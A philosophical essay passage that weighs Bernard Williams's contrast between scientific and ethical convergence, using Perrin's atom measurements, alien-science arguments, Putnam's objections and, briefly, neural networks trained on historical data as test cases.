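# Scientific and mathematical convergence as a model for moral convergence

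## Why science might converge and ethics might not: Bernard Williams's argument

Moral convergence is the possibility that people with different moral beliefs would come to agree after enough careful thought. Philosophers are interested in it largely because of what agreement seems to show in science. Chemists with different religions, politics and training agree that water contains hydrogen and oxygen, and the obvious explanation is that it does. If people everywhere came to agree that torture is always wrong, the explanation might likewise be that torture is always wrong, or it might be that all humans share certain feelings, or that laws and schools had made their societies more alike.

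In chapter 8 of *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), the British moral philosopher Bernard Williams (1929–2003) argued that the scientific and ethical cases differ. His argument relies on two ideas, convergence and explanation by the facts. Convergence is agreement among inquirers who started from different beliefs, methods or makeup. An explanation by the facts explains their agreement by citing the truth of what they agree on, and does not work without it.

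### The argument

Williams begins with two kinds of disagreement. When two children want the same bun, nobody supposes that either has failed to notice something. But when two people who speak the same language look at an object in good light and disagree over whether it is a pen, it seems that somebody has made a mistake. Either dispute might end in agreement, but in different ways, and Williams thinks that how people come to agree matters more than how much they agree.

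He does not number his steps. Set out as premises and a conclusion, they run roughly as follows:

1. The basic difference between science and ethics lies in what would best explain agreement under the most favourable conditions. It does not lie in how much agreement there is.
2. Scientists can coherently hope to converge on answers, where the best explanation of their convergence is that the answers represent how things are.
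3. This hope has content because scientists can aim at a description of the world that depends as little as possible on the peculiarities of the describers, and that helps to explain how they were able to reach it.
4. In ethics, people who share a concept such as "cruel" often agree because of what they observe. But they have that concept, and not some other, because they live in one kind of society and not another.
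5. To ask whether one society's concepts are better than another's, people need general terms such as "right", and the world does not guide the use of those terms.
6. Therefore, even if everyone came to agree on general ethical questions, it would be a mistake to say that the ethical facts had guided them there.

Williams's conclusion is conditional, which readers often miss. He writes that convergence in ethical outlook "might well" happen, at least among human beings. Neither growing moral agreement across the world nor a century of deadlock in physics would affect his argument. A case in which moral facts help explain moral agreement would count against it. Cottingham's *Pure Enquiry, the Absolute Conception, and Convergence* (2025) describes Williams as a pessimist about the prospects for ethical convergence, and cites a later passage in which he calls human beings "to some degree a mess".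 Williams may well have been a pessimist, but his argument does not depend on it.

### The absolute conception

Some philosophers deny that "how things are" can explain anybody's beliefs. Richard Rorty, the American pragmatist, argued for this with a dilemma. If we describe the world in our usual terms, as a place with stars, people and grass, we can truly say that grass affects our beliefs about grass, but this only repeats what we already believe. If we instead try to think of the world before anyone has described it, we have nothing to say about it.

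Williams answers that we can use only some of our beliefs, the ones that depend as little as possible on our own point of view and its quirks. He calls the result the absolute conception, a description of the world that any investigators could reach, however different they were from humans. It would not include the fact that grass is green, since investigators with different eyes might have no concept of green, and perhaps none of grass. Williams still holds that we know grass is green. He is contrasting science with ethics, and plenty of knowledge lies outside science.

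The American philosopher Hilary Putnam, a critic of the idea, illustrates it in *Bernard Williams and the Absolute Conception of the World* (1992) with two people on a hillside. Elmer is at the top and Ermintrude at the bottom, and each looks tiny to the other. One description of their sizes, positions and the sources of light, together with the laws of optics, explains both views, and both people can accept it. Williams hopes that a perfected physics would do the same for every local view of the world, using only properties such as mass, charge and extension.

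Cottingham traces the idea to Williams's 1978 book on Descartes. Descartes believed that God had given humans a power of reason which, properly used, shows them the world as it really is. Williams kept the ambition to know the world as it really is, but replaced God with convergence. He took the idea of convergence from the American philosopher C. S. Peirce, who held in 1871 that human opinion tends in the long run to a settled form, free of what is accidental in any one person's thinking. Cottingham adds that Descartes thought the same power of reason reveals simple truths about goodness as well as truths of mathematics. On Descartes's view, then, one would expect ethics to converge just as science does, so Williams did not inherit the split between the two subjects from him.

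Williams also wants the absolute conception to help explain how creatures like us could arrive at it, and he points to evolutionary biology and the study of the brain. He concedes that such an explanation cannot draw only on the absolute conception, because beliefs and theories are psychological and social. Thomas's *The Ethical Philosophy of Bernard Williams* (2024) therefore describes the world of modern science as "maximally – but not totally" independent of the knower. Putnam thinks the concession ruins the idea of an absolute conception.

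### Thick concepts and the hypertraditional society

A different objection accepts that the world guides scientists but holds that it guides moral judgment too. The best evidence for this comes from what Williams calls thick ethical concepts, which describe and evaluate at once. His examples include coward, lie, brutality and gratitude. Thin concepts, such as right, good and ought, only evaluate. Calling a man a coward criticises him, but it also makes a claim that can turn out false, for instance if he stood his ground. Williams calls such concepts "world-guided". Jardine, in *Science, Ethics, and Objectivity* (1995), explains this in causal terms: when competent people apply a world-guided concept, the way the relevant states of affairs act on them explains why their judgments are reliable.

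Williams, like Philippa Foot, Iris Murdoch and John McDowell, held that the description and the evaluation in a thick concept cannot be separated. Richard Hare held that a thick concept combines a neutral description with a separate instruction about what to do, so the facts would account for the description and the evaluation would be an addition to it. Putnam uses the word "cruel" to illustrate why the two cannot be separated. Someone who had learned only to match the word to obvious cases such as torture, with no sense of why people care about cruelty, would not understand speakers who described an apparent kindness as a subtle form of it. There may be no neutral word that covers the same cases as "cruel".

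So Williams has to concede something to ethics, and he works out how much by imagining a "hypertraditional" society. Its members are as alike as possible and hardly ever reflect in general terms. They all use certain thick concepts, and nobody asks whether they ought to. Williams asks whether these people have ethical knowledge. On a standard account, a person knows something if she believes it, it is true, and the link between the belief and the truth is not accidental. For example, someone who sees a six on a die knows it is a six partly because she would have believed "four" had it landed on four. Members of the society can meet this condition, because they withdraw a judgment when the circumstances turn out to differ from what they thought.

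A visitor to the hypertraditional society might refuse to make its members' judgments, which raises the question of whether those judgments can be true. If the visitor agrees that the headman spoke truly in calling a boy by some local term of praise, it seems that he should be willing to call the boy that himself. Williams replies with an example from school slang. Suppose that only pupils may call a certain building "Weeds". An outsider cannot say "Robertson is at Weeds" without posing as a pupil, but he can say that a pupil who said so was right. The visitor is in the same position, except that he also has no word of his own for what the local term refers to.

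Whether the members have knowledge then depends on what we take them to be doing. We might see them as trying, in their local way, to find the same truth about values that everyone else is after. Their judgments then have general implications that they have never examined and that would probably not survive examination, so they are unlikely to know much. But if we see their judgments as part of a way of life they have come to inhabit, the judgments have no such implications, and the members do have ethical knowledge.

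Williams also concludes that "reflection can destroy knowledge". The entry *Bernard Williams* (2006) in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with the concept of brutality. Once a society has settled when the concept applies, there can be facts about brutality, and people can know them. A society that loses the concept also loses that knowledge.

### Why local agreement does not add up to general agreement

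In a commentary printed with the 2006 edition, A. W. Moore explains the crucial step more plainly than Williams does. A good explanation of why people agree about what oxygen is like can use the concept of oxygen, by saying that they agree because of what they have discovered about it. A good explanation of why the members of some society agree about which acts are chaste has to include why they have the concept of chastity at all, since many societies do without it. That part of the explanation comes from outside their way of life and cannot itself use the concept, so it cannot show that they agree because of an insight into chastity.

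A fair objection is that colour has a similar problem, since our colour concepts depend on our eyes. Williams thinks colour differs from ethics because, with colour, "what explains also justifies". An account of colour vision shows how it helps us find our way around the physical world, which is all we wanted from it, and people who learn the account still call grass green. An account of ethical concepts might likewise show how they help people find their way around a social world. But that would be one social world among other possible ones, and a reflective person is asking whether it is a good one compared with the alternatives. Answering that question takes ethical argument, in terms such as "right" and "best", and not just sociology.

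Williams says very little here to show that the world does not guide the use of thin terms, beyond remarking that philosophers like Hare chose those terms because they looked like pure evaluation. His better point is that a theory of vision explains why people sometimes see things wrongly, and a believer in moral truth must similarly explain why so many people have got morality wrong. The believer could try to do so by appealing to ignorance and self-interest. Williams doubts that such an explanation would be needed, because moral differences already have plenty of credible explanations in which neither side has failed to detect anything.

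Williams leaves open one kind of ethical objectivity, in which investigators might learn enough about human needs and motives to show that a certain kind of life is best for human beings. He thinks this unlikely because Aristotle's list of virtues differs a good deal from any list people would draw up now, and human nature seems to allow for both. If investigators did show this, people would converge mainly in how they lived and what they wanted, and their moral beliefs would converge as a result.

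### Realism, objectivity and the parity reply

Realism about a subject is the view that it has truths independent of what anyone thinks or says. Moore (2009), in *Realism and the Absolute Conception*, stresses that philosophers can be realists about one subject and not another, and that Williams accepts realism about science but opposes it in ethics. The philosopher Justin Clarke-Doane calls a question objective if, when two people disagree about it, at most one of them is right. In *Précis of Morality and Mathematics*, Clarke-Doane (2024) argues that realism and objectivity, which people tend to treat as the same idea, are in tension.

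Premises about explanation do not by themselves refute moral realism, because a realist could hold that some moral truths never explain why anybody believes them. According to Cottingham, Derek Parfit thought that some moral claims are as true as any claim could be, and that no part of reality makes them true. Someone with this view could accept much of what Williams says about convergence and remain a realist.

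A defender of moral truth can reply with a parity argument, which holds that a given objection to moral truth counts equally against mathematical truth. Water acts on a chemist's instruments, but numbers don't act on anything, so they did not cause mathematicians to agree that there are infinitely many primes. Yet few people conclude that there is no truth about primes. If the lack of guidance by the world is no objection to mathematical truth, the argument goes, it is no objection to moral truth either. Clarke-Doane quotes two philosophers with opposing views. Putnam called the arguments against realism in the two subjects "virtually identical", and complained that philosophers who resist them in mathematics often accept them in ethics. Clarke-Doane objects that Putnam asserted this parity without arguing for it. Roger Crisp, by contrast, placed mathematics among the practices that develop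 "because that is the way things are", but thought that morality serves human well-being and might have taken another form if human motives had been different.

Williams anticipated the comparison with mathematics but gave it only a few sentences. He says that if people from another culture seemed to deny a truth of arithmetic, we would look for a better translator, and that we do not react to moral disagreement this way. He also points out that every consistent piece of mathematics belongs to mathematics, however useless it may be, while consistent moral outlooks can conflict in ways that keep them from being parts of one subject. These differences are real, but neither explains why mathematicians agree. Williams also grants that the idea of an independent reality is "at least problematical" in mathematics, so it is unclear where mathematics fits in his contrast between science and ethics.

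### Four explanations of agreement, and three questions

Williams mostly contrasts two explanations of why people agree, one based on the facts and the other on their society. When we also consider mathematics, it helps to distinguish at least four possible explanations of any agreement.

People may agree because of the facts, as chemists do about water. A rough test is whether they would have believed something else if the facts had been different. This test works well for water but badly for arithmetic, since nobody can describe a situation in which 7 + 8 is not 15.

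People may agree because they share a similar makeup. For example, they agree that lemons taste sour partly because of what is in lemons and partly because they have similar tongues. Such agreement could be universal among humans without extending to other species.

Agreement may come from a shared source or from pressure to agree. Two pupils who hand in the same wrong answer have probably copied it. Agreeing under pressure can be more respectable than copying. Williams describes people who must live together in one society and who want agreement more than they want to express their different outlooks. If they end up with common principles, their need to agree explains much of the convergence.

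Finally, people may converge because the subject has no simple alternatives. Anyone who covers a floor edge to edge with identical regular tiles will use triangles, squares or hexagons, because no other regular shape fits. This is true even of tilers who have never met and whose brains differ. A realist about geometry will say that the facts still explain the convergence, since the lack of alternatives is itself a geometrical fact. That may be right, but the explanation seems to work equally well for someone who doubts that shapes exist apart from physical objects and minds.

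An agreement can have more than one of these explanations. Three questions help to sort them out in a particular case:

1. Do independent reasoners agree? Reasoners are independent if we cannot put their agreement down to copying, shared teaching or a shared source.
2. What best explains their agreement?
3. Would that explanation reach aliens or machines? That is, would it lead us to expect the same conclusion from reasoners with different bodies, senses, needs or histories?

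Williams's definition of the absolute conception already covers aliens, since any investigators could reach it. He expected far less agreement with them in ethics. He thought that even if a study of human nature did show which life is best for human beings, aliens would come into human ethics only through rules of mutual restraint, like those of a nonaggression treaty.

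## Atoms, and whether alien physicists would find them

Williams's contrast needs at least one scientific agreement that the facts clearly explain. The existence of atoms is a good candidate, because leading scientists doubted it and then changed their minds. In 1900 the German chemist Wilhelm Ostwald and the Austrian physicist Ernst Mach regarded atoms as a convenient device for organising observations. That was reasonable, since nobody had detected a single atom. Ten years later almost every physicist and chemist believed that atoms existed. Ostwald announced in 1909 that he had changed his mind, citing among his reasons new experiments on Brownian motion, the constant jiggling of tiny grains in a liquid. Mach seems never to have been fully convinced.

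The French physicist Jean Perrin carried out many of those experiments. In *Les Atomes* (1913), he combined them with other people's work into a single argument, which philosophers still use as a standard example of evidence for something nobody can see.

### Perrin's thirteen measurements

If matter consists of molecules, any given amount of gas contains a definite number of them. Avogadro's number is the number of molecules in a standard amount, about two grams for hydrogen. It would not exist if matter were continuous. Perrin listed thirteen ways of calculating it.

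One of them used grains of gamboge, a yellow resin, suspended in water. Gravity pulls the grains down, but water molecules keep knocking them about, so they never all settle. The grains thin out with height for the same reason that air is thinner up a mountain, only much faster, because a grain is so much heavier than a molecule of air. If there are n₀ grains at one level, the number n at a height h above it is

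n = n₀ × e^(−Nmgh/RT)

Here N is Avogadro's number, m is the mass of a grain minus the mass of the water it displaces, g is the strength of gravity and T is the temperature. R is the gas constant, which chemists already knew from work on ordinary gases. Perrin could measure everything in the formula except N. In one series he counted grains through a microscope at four levels, each 0.03 millimetres above the last, and found them in the proportions 100, 47, 23 and 12. Given the mass of his grains, these proportions give N as about 7 × 10²³.

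He also followed single grains to see how far they wandered. Albert Einstein had shown in 1905 that the average squared distance a grain travels along a line in time t should be RTt/(3πηrN), where r is the grain's radius, η is the liquid's viscosity, and N is again the only unknown.

Physicists also estimated N from sunlight and from radium, without using grains in water. Air molecules scatter blue light more than red, which is why the sky is blue. The same air would scatter more light if it consisted of fewer, larger molecules, so the brightness of the sky compared with the sun gives a value for N. Radium gives off alpha particles, each of which turns into an atom of helium. Physicists counted the particles, measured how much helium gas built up, and worked out how many atoms a given volume of gas contains.

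The table compares seven of Perrin's thirteen values with 6.02214076 × 10²³, the exact value that an international agreement on units set in 2019.

| Method | Perrin's value (× 10²³) | Difference from the exact value |
|---|---|---|
| Viscosity of gases | 6.2 | +3% |
| Thinning of grains with height | 6.83 | +13% |
| Wandering of single grains | 6.88 | +14% |
| Cloudiness of fluids near their critical point | 7.5 | +25% |
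| Blue of the sky | 6.0 | less than 1% |
| Spectrum of light from hot bodies | 6.4 | +6% |
| Helium from radium | 6.4 | +6% |

The other six values also lie between 6.0 and 7.5. Perrin put a question mark beside his figure for the sky, so its closeness to the true value is partly luck.

### Could the agreement be a coincidence?

Suppose that there were no molecules, and that each method produced its number for some unrelated reason. Take the range from 0 to 15 × 10²³ and cut it into ten equal bands. All thirteen of Perrin's values fall in one band, from 6.0 to 7.5. If each method were equally likely to land in any band, the first could land anywhere, and each of the other twelve would have one chance in ten of joining it. The chance that all thirteen share a band is then

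(1/10)¹² = 10⁻¹²

or one in a million million.

This calculation slightly overstates the case, because anyone who draws the bands already knows where Perrin's values lie. The probability that thirteen random values would all fall within some stretch a tenth as long as the whole range, wherever that stretch might be, is about 1.2 × 10⁻¹¹, which is twelve times the earlier figure but still tiny.

A more serious problem is that the methods are not all independent. Four of them use Brownian motion and four use radioactivity. The thirteen methods rely on about six separate physical effects: the viscosity of gases, Brownian motion, scattered light, the glow of hot bodies, electrically charged droplets and radioactivity. The chance that six random values share a band is (1/10)⁵, or one in 100,000. The two Brownian values in the table agree with each other much better than either agrees with the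 true value, so they probably share an error. Experimenters who know what answer to expect also tend to stop looking for mistakes once they get it. But it is hard to see how such errors could have brought the values from scattered light, Brownian motion and radioactivity so close together if there were no molecules.

One in 100,000 is the chance that the methods would agree if their results were random, not the chance that molecules don't exist. To judge whether molecules exist, we have to compare explanations of the agreement. The American philosopher Wesley Salmon argued in 1984 that the best explanation of Perrin's results is a common cause: the experiments agree because they all involve the same molecules. Bas van Fraassen, who thinks that a scientific theory need only be right about what we can observe, replied in 2009 that philosophers had misread Perrin. On his account, Perrin showed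 that the quantities in the molecular theory could be measured and that the measurements agreed, which is what scientists ask of any good theory. Van Fraassen can therefore accept every figure in the table without believing in molecules, but he has no explanation of why the figures agree. He thinks science doesn't have to provide one, but I doubt that many of Perrin's readers would have been content with that.

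### Why the scientists agreed

Williams asked for convergence that is best explained by the answer representing how things are. Here, the methods agreed because molecules exist, and the scientists agreed because the methods did. If molecules were ten times heavier, two grams of hydrogen would contain a tenth as many of them, and Perrin's grains would have thinned out ten times more slowly with height. He would have reported a number near 6 × 10²², and his readers would have believed it.

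The other explanations of agreement explain the agreement about atoms poorly. Humans have no inborn tendency to believe in molecules, and Ostwald's pride and reputation gave him strong reasons to keep denying them. Shared teaching does explain why most people believe in atoms today, since they read about them at school. Moore points out that reference books can be enough to explain how someone acquired the belief that water contains hydrogen, but that explaining how the belief counts as knowledge requires going back to the fact that water contains hydrogen.

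### Would aliens find atoms?

The absolute conception is supposed to be open to any investigators, however different from humans, and Perrin's results are encouraging here. No human sense responds to a single molecule, so his argument didn't rely on what human senses are good at. It also drew on several methods, so a species without eyes, which would know nothing about the blue of the sky, could still measure how gases flow or how much helium radium gives off. This variety makes it unlikely that the methods agree by coincidence, or that the idea of atoms is a by-product of the human body.

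Aliens could find how many atoms are in a particular lump of gold, and their count should match ours. But they would not find the number 6.022 × 10²³, because it depends on the gram, a human unit, and is exact only because a committee defined it that way.

The American philosopher Nicholas Rescher was less confident. In "Extraterrestrial Science" (1985), he attacked the assumption that because there is one world, there must be one science. He argued that a science comes from the interaction between the world and a particular kind of inquirer, so different inquirers may well produce different sciences. He described three ways this could happen.

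Aliens might have different interests from ours. A society of porpoises could develop a sophisticated theory of moving water and no theory of crystals, and mole-like creatures might never think of studying light. Aliens might also formulate their knowledge differently. Jellyfish-like creatures in a soupy sea, with few solid objects to count or measure, might compare quantities without using numbers, and their geometry might deal with flexible shapes and ignore fixed sizes. The computer scientist Marvin Minsky, however, argued that almost any intelligence would discover arithmetic. Finally, aliens might have different concepts, and so explain familiar events in ways that have no counterpart in our theories.

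The particle physicist Daniel Whiteson and the cartoonist Andy Warner reach a similar view in their book *Do Aliens Speak Physics?* (2025). They start from the Drake equation, which estimates how many civilisations in our galaxy we might hear from, and multiply the result by four more fractions. The Planetary Society's interview with both authors, also titled *Do Aliens Speak Physics?* (2025), lists these as the fractions of civilisations that do science, that we could come to understand, that ask questions like ours, and that reach answers like ours.

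If each of the four fractions were a half, their product would be small. Only one civilisation in sixteen would share its physics with us, although half of those that asked our questions would have found our answers. So someone can be pessimistic about an interstellar physics conference and still be quite optimistic about convergence, which depends only on the last fraction. Johnston (2025), in *If you met an alien, what would you say to it?*, describes that fraction differently, as whether human science would benefit from the aliens' answers. In the interview, Whiteson imagines patient, friendly aliens who know how the universe works but whose explanations no human is clever enough to follow. Their physics might agree with ours wherever the two overlap, even if human science could not benefit from their answers.

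Much of the book's evidence concerns the earlier fractions. In the extract *What If Aliens Don't Actually Do Science?*, Whiteson and Warner point out that people made swords, bread and beer for thousands of years without knowing why their methods worked. Different societies repeatedly discovered fermentation independently, and most of them credited it to a god. They converged on the technique but not on the explanation. Aliens who arrive in a starship might likewise have excellent engines and no theory of how they work. Whiteson and Warner think the crucial question is whether aliens share the human desire to explain things, and that nobody can know this before meeting some.

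Whiteson argues in *Aliens might not have the same physics as us* that physicists such as Carl Sagan move too quickly from the claim that our laws hold everywhere to the claim that everyone must discover them. Distant black holes obey the second law of thermodynamics, which nineteenth-century scientists worked out from primitive engines and flasks of gas, but we cannot infer from this what any aliens living near them believe. Whiteson is right about this, but Williams said only that any investigators *could* reach the absolute conception. A species that never wonders about gases is therefore no more a counterexample to his claim than a human who never studied chemistry.

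### Different questions, different notation and incompatible answers

Rescher, Whiteson and Warner describe many ways in which alien science could differ from ours, and most of them are compatible with convergence. The porpoises know nothing about crystals, so they do not disagree with us about them, and if they took up the subject, they might say just what we say. The same is true of the aliens Johnston describes from the book, who are so small that they meet quantum effects in daily life, or so large that they feel the pull of dark matter. They would probably begin with different questions and find different things obvious, but they could still ask Perrin's question about the grains.

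A difference in notation is also harmless. Human physicists can describe a swinging pendulum with Newton's forces or with the energies that Joseph-Louis Lagrange used a century later. The equations look different but give the same motion. Moore borrows a comparison from the American philosopher W. V. Quine, who imagined finding the diameter of an impenetrable sphere either with calipers or by running a tape around it and dividing by pi. Moore uses the comparison to correct a common misreading of Williams, whose argument does not require a single privileged set of concepts for every species to find. Investigators may have to choose between several sets, and the choice may reflect their own needs.

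Alien physics would challenge convergence only if the aliens asked our question, understood it as we do, and reached an answer incompatible with ours. The challenge would be serious if their answer also worked as well as ours. For example, they might hold that matter is continuous at every scale, yet predict as accurately as we do how suspended grains thin out with height, how bright the sky is, and how much helium radium produces. Nobody has described such a theory. If one appeared, we would first need to check whether we had mistranslated "continuous".

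Rescher's alien concepts are the hard case, because they might produce either a difference in notation or an incompatible answer. Moore offers a way to tell which. He thinks we can use the concepts of one scientific system to say what makes another true, and so explain how the two fit together. If we could do that with an alien theory, it would be another description of what we already believe in. If we could not, it might be a real rival, or we might not have understood it.

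### Two versions of quantum mechanics

Human physics has at least one pair of rival theories that predict the same results for every ordinary experiment. Quantum mechanics describes an electron by a wave, which gives the chances of finding the electron in different places. According to the Copenhagen version, which Niels Bohr, Werner Heisenberg and others developed in the 1920s, the electron generally has no definite position until somebody measures it, and chance is a basic feature of nature. In the version David Bohm published in 1952, the electron always has a definite position, and the wave guides it along an exact path. We need chances only because we don't know where the electron started. If the starting positions follow the probabilities given by the wave, Bohm's theory makes the same predictions as standard quantum mechanics.

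James Cushing, a physicist and philosopher, asked why nearly everybody had learned the Copenhagen version. In *Quantum Mechanics: Historical Contingency and the Copenhagen Hegemony* (1994) he argued that the evidence had not settled the matter. The French physicist Louis de Broglie presented a theory much like Bohm's at a conference in 1927, but Wolfgang Pauli objected to it and de Broglie soon gave it up. In 1932 the mathematician John von Neumann published a proof that seemed to rule out all theories of this kind. Grete Hermann pointed out in 1935 that the proof relied on an assumption that need not hold in such theories, but few physicists noticed until John Bell made a similar criticism in the 1960s. By then the Copenhagen version had been in the textbooks for a generation. Cushing thought that with a few changes in timing, physicists could have adopted a theory like Bohm's in the 1920s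 and later dismissed the Copenhagen version as an odd and unnecessary alternative.

These answers are incompatible, because the electron either had a position before the measurement or did not. If Cushing is right, the long agreement on the Copenhagen version was also a convergence among scientists that the facts do not fully explain. Shared teaching, the prestige of its founders and a faulty proof explain much of it. Williams's question about what best explains agreement therefore has different answers within physics, as well as between physics and ethics.

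Cushing's alternative history gives no reason to doubt atoms, however. Both versions of quantum mechanics contain electrons and atoms and use the same equation for the wave, and physicists would still have had Perrin's table and read it the same way. The contingency concerns what an electron does when nobody is measuring it, which the evidence does not settle. It may also be temporary, since a later theory may favour one version. Bohm's theory is harder to combine with relativity, which many physicists count against it. If aliens have quantum mechanics, we could reasonably expect them to have found atoms too, and to disagree with us, or with one another, about what the wave means. Nobody can test this on aliens, but neural networks that learn physics from data offer a partial substitute.

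### Putnam's objections: colour and heat

Even if aliens would find atoms, Putnam denies that this gives Williams what he needs. His first objection concerns what Williams leaves out of the absolute conception. Williams follows Descartes in separating primary qualities, such as mass and extension, from secondary qualities, such as colour and heat, which he thinks depend on the observer. In *Bernard Williams and the Absolute Conception of the World*, Putnam replies that physics treats temperature as an objective property, and that it appears in the most fundamental theories. Temperature is the T in Perrin's formula. Words such as "hot" and "lukewarm" do depend on our bodies and purposes, but that is a reason to replace them with numbers, not to deny that some things are hotter than others.

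Colour is a harder case. Putnam cites the philosopher Jonathan Westphal, who proposed that a surface is green if it reflects little red light compared with light of other colours. This property depends on the surface and the light, not on people. On this view, a colour-blind person who sees a red surface as grey is mistaken, and a colour chart can show it. The vagueness of "green" does not show that surfaces have no colour, just as the vagueness of the ordinary word "second" does not show that events take no time.

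Putnam is plainly right about heat, and he may be right about colour. But convergence depends on which concepts independent inquirers would come to use. An alien with the right instruments could learn to sort surfaces into green and not green, but it would have little reason to unless it wanted to understand humans or other animals with similar eyes. Anyone who studies gases closely, however, has a reason to think about molecules. If green turns out to be perfectly objective, Williams has drawn his line in the wrong place, but atoms are still on the objective side of it. Putnam anticipates a similar reply, that the contrast between colours and values would survive. He says only that we don't need an elaborate metaphysical theory to notice that we don't perceive values through an organ like the eye.

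### Putnam's objections: what beliefs are about

Putnam's other, deeper objection is that "about" is not a term of physics. Physics could in principle predict every movement of Perrin's hand as he wrote *Les Atomes*, but it could not establish that the resulting marks were about molecules. Nor could it establish that Ostwald came to agree with Perrin, since two people agree only if their beliefs have the same content. So the absolute conception cannot explain convergence on itself. Williams had already conceded this, and Putnam asks whether it makes the absolute conception absolute only from our own local point of view, in which case even Rorty might accept it.

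The problem is worse for Williams because he was sympathetic to Quine's argument that there is often no fact about what a word refers to. Quine held that nothing settles whether the name "Tabitha" refers to Quine's cat or to the universe minus the cat, since a clever enough translator could make either reading fit everything he said. Putnam (2001), in *Reply to Bernard Williams' 'Philosophy as a Humanistic Discipline'*, applies this to Williams's imagined aliens. Converging means ending up with the same beliefs, so if there are facts about what anyone believes only relative to a scheme of translation, the same is true of whether the aliens have converged with us. Putnam concludes that for physics to be absolute, physicists' words must objectively refer to things, and so at least one idea from outside physics must be absolute too.

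### Williams's replies and Moore's defence

Williams answered some of Putnam's earlier criticisms in "Terrestrial Thoughts, Extraterrestrial Science", a review for the London Review of Books. Putnam had argued that there is no fixed number of objects in the world, since a grove of five trees might count as one object, or five, or six. Williams replied that this shows only that "object" is a bad word to count with, and that there are still five trees. Putnam had also appealed to the role of the observer in quantum theory. Williams replied that if quantum theory gives observers a role, that includes observers elsewhere in the universe, so the role is not peculiar to humans.

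Williams's best argument in the review concerns surprise. Suppose we met aliens who were investigating the world successfully but had nothing like quantum theory. We would want to know whether we could explain their theory or they could explain ours, and we would be puzzled if neither side could. We wouldn't be puzzled in that way if they wore different clothes. Williams objects that if every description is equally and merely ours, as Putnam seems to think, then alien physics should be no more puzzling than alien "fashions or food". This shows that we already expect something of physics that we don't expect of clothes, which Putnam needs to explain, but it doesn't prove that physics would converge.

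Williams (2000), in *Philosophy as a Humanistic Discipline*, distinguishes between using words that refer to the world and explaining how they refer. The absolute conception has to be stated in such words. Explaining how they refer is a job for philosophy, which Williams never claimed would be part of the absolute conception. He agrees with Putnam that any attempt to reduce reference to physics is "doomed". He also denies that an absolute description would be better than a local one, since it would be of little use for many purposes, including understanding ourselves.

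Moore defends Williams in a similar way. He says that critics such as Putnam overlook Williams's concession and take him to claim that the absolute conception explains itself. In Moore's view, the conception has to supply only part of the explanation, and for atoms that part is that there are atoms. He admits that Williams's wording sometimes encouraged the critics' misreading.

The distinction between using words and explaining them answers one version of Putnam's objection, but not the version about convergence. If there were no fact about what "molecule" refers to, there would be no fact about whether Perrin and Ostwald agreed. Williams could answer this version most easily by giving up his sympathy for Quine's argument. Putnam recommends this and says it would greatly improve the position, though he thinks it would create another problem. To decide what people mean, we have to judge which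 interpretations of them are reasonable. So if there are facts about what people mean, some judgments that rely on a standard of reasonableness are objective. Williams could then no longer deny that moral judgments are objective merely because they rely on standards too.

Putnam also assumes that the absolute conception is meant to be a complete description of the world, so facts about belief must either appear in it or not exist. Moore nearly accepts this. He thinks the absolute conception must be able to indicate what makes any piece of knowledge true, if only through a story from which the truth follows in a relaxed sense. This is a lot to require, and neither Moore nor Williams shows in detail how it could be done.

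The argument about ethics does not depend on whether alien physicists would find atoms. A good explanation of why Ostwald came to agree with Perrin mentions beliefs, experiments, journals and molecules. It does not matter that physics has no word for "belief" or "journal". Without the molecules, we can't explain why the numbers matched. Agreement about chastity is different, on Williams's view, because part of its explanation cannot use the concept of chastity. Putnam's objections show that Williams had too narrow an idea of what is objective, and perhaps too grand an idea of what physics might describe. They don't identify a moral fact that explains moral agreement in the way molecules explain agreement about Avogadro's number.

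Putnam gives an example in which scientific and moral agreement are hard to separate. The Aztecs sacrificed people partly because they believed that supernatural beings would be angry if they stopped. Williams accepts that we can call that belief false, but he does not think we can usefully call the Aztec way of life wrong, because it is too distant from ours to be a real option for us. Putnam objects that the sacrifices depended on the belief, so it is arbitrary to judge one and not the other. He has a point about the practice, but the example also suggests how people could come to agree in ethics without any moral facts to guide them. If the Aztecs had learned that no such beings existed, they would have lost one of their main reasons for the sacrifices, and a fact about the natural world would explain much of the change.

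## Neural networks that learn physics from data

Agreement between large language models and physicists is very weak evidence of convergence, although these models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, might be the most obvious machine stand-ins for alien physicists. They solve hard physics problems and usually agree with physicists about how gravity works. However, they learn by predicting the next word in an enormous collection of human writing, which includes Newton's laws, textbooks that explain them and countless worked exercises. A language model that gives the right formula for gravity has therefore learned it from people rather than discovered it independently.

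Networks that learn only from measurements are a better test. A neural network is a program containing many adjustable numbers, called weights, which training gradually changes to improve the network's predictions. If the training data consist only of the positions of planets, the network cannot have learned the idea of a force from human writing. It is still not wholly independent of us, because people choose its design, its data and what counts as a good prediction, and these choices affect which theory it finds.

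### The 1911 test

Another option is to train a system only on human texts from before a discovery. In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed training an AI system only on knowledge available up to 1911, to see whether it could develop general relativity as Einstein did in 1915. According to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*, he meant this as a test of whether a machine has general intelligence.

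This test of convergence would rule out copying Einstein's answer, but the system would share almost everything else with Einstein, including his own early work. By 1911 he had argued that gravity and acceleration are indistinguishable in a small enough region, and had predicted that gravity bends light. If the system succeeded, it would show that two inquirers with the same starting point can reach the same theory, which is a much weaker claim than that Williams's "any investigators" would converge. Failure would be little evidence against convergence, since nearly every physicist alive in 1911 would have failed too.

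Early attempts to get language models trained on old texts to make later discoveries have not gone well, the Chinese journalist 张 (2026) reports in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model on texts from before 1900 and described to it the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of a photon, but it mostly imitated the style of old physics without making progress. Another team trained a model on texts up to 1930 and found that it could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s, because old documents often carry the wrong date and later knowledge leaks into the training data.

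Even without leaks, it is unclear how strongly the evidence available in 1911 supported general relativity. Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues in *LLMs can't jump* (2026) that Einstein had too few observations to generalise from, so he had to leap to new axioms and then work out their consequences. If he is right, another physicist with the same data could reasonably have chosen different axioms, and physicists needed later observations to reach agreement.

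### Predicting orbits without a law of gravity

Planetary motion allows a cleaner experiment because astronomers learned to predict it before they could explain it. In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves in an ellipse with the sun at one focus, which let him predict where planets would be. Later that century, Isaac Newton derived the ellipses from a law of gravity that also explains falling apples and the tides. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network that had learned to predict planets' positions would also find Newton's law.

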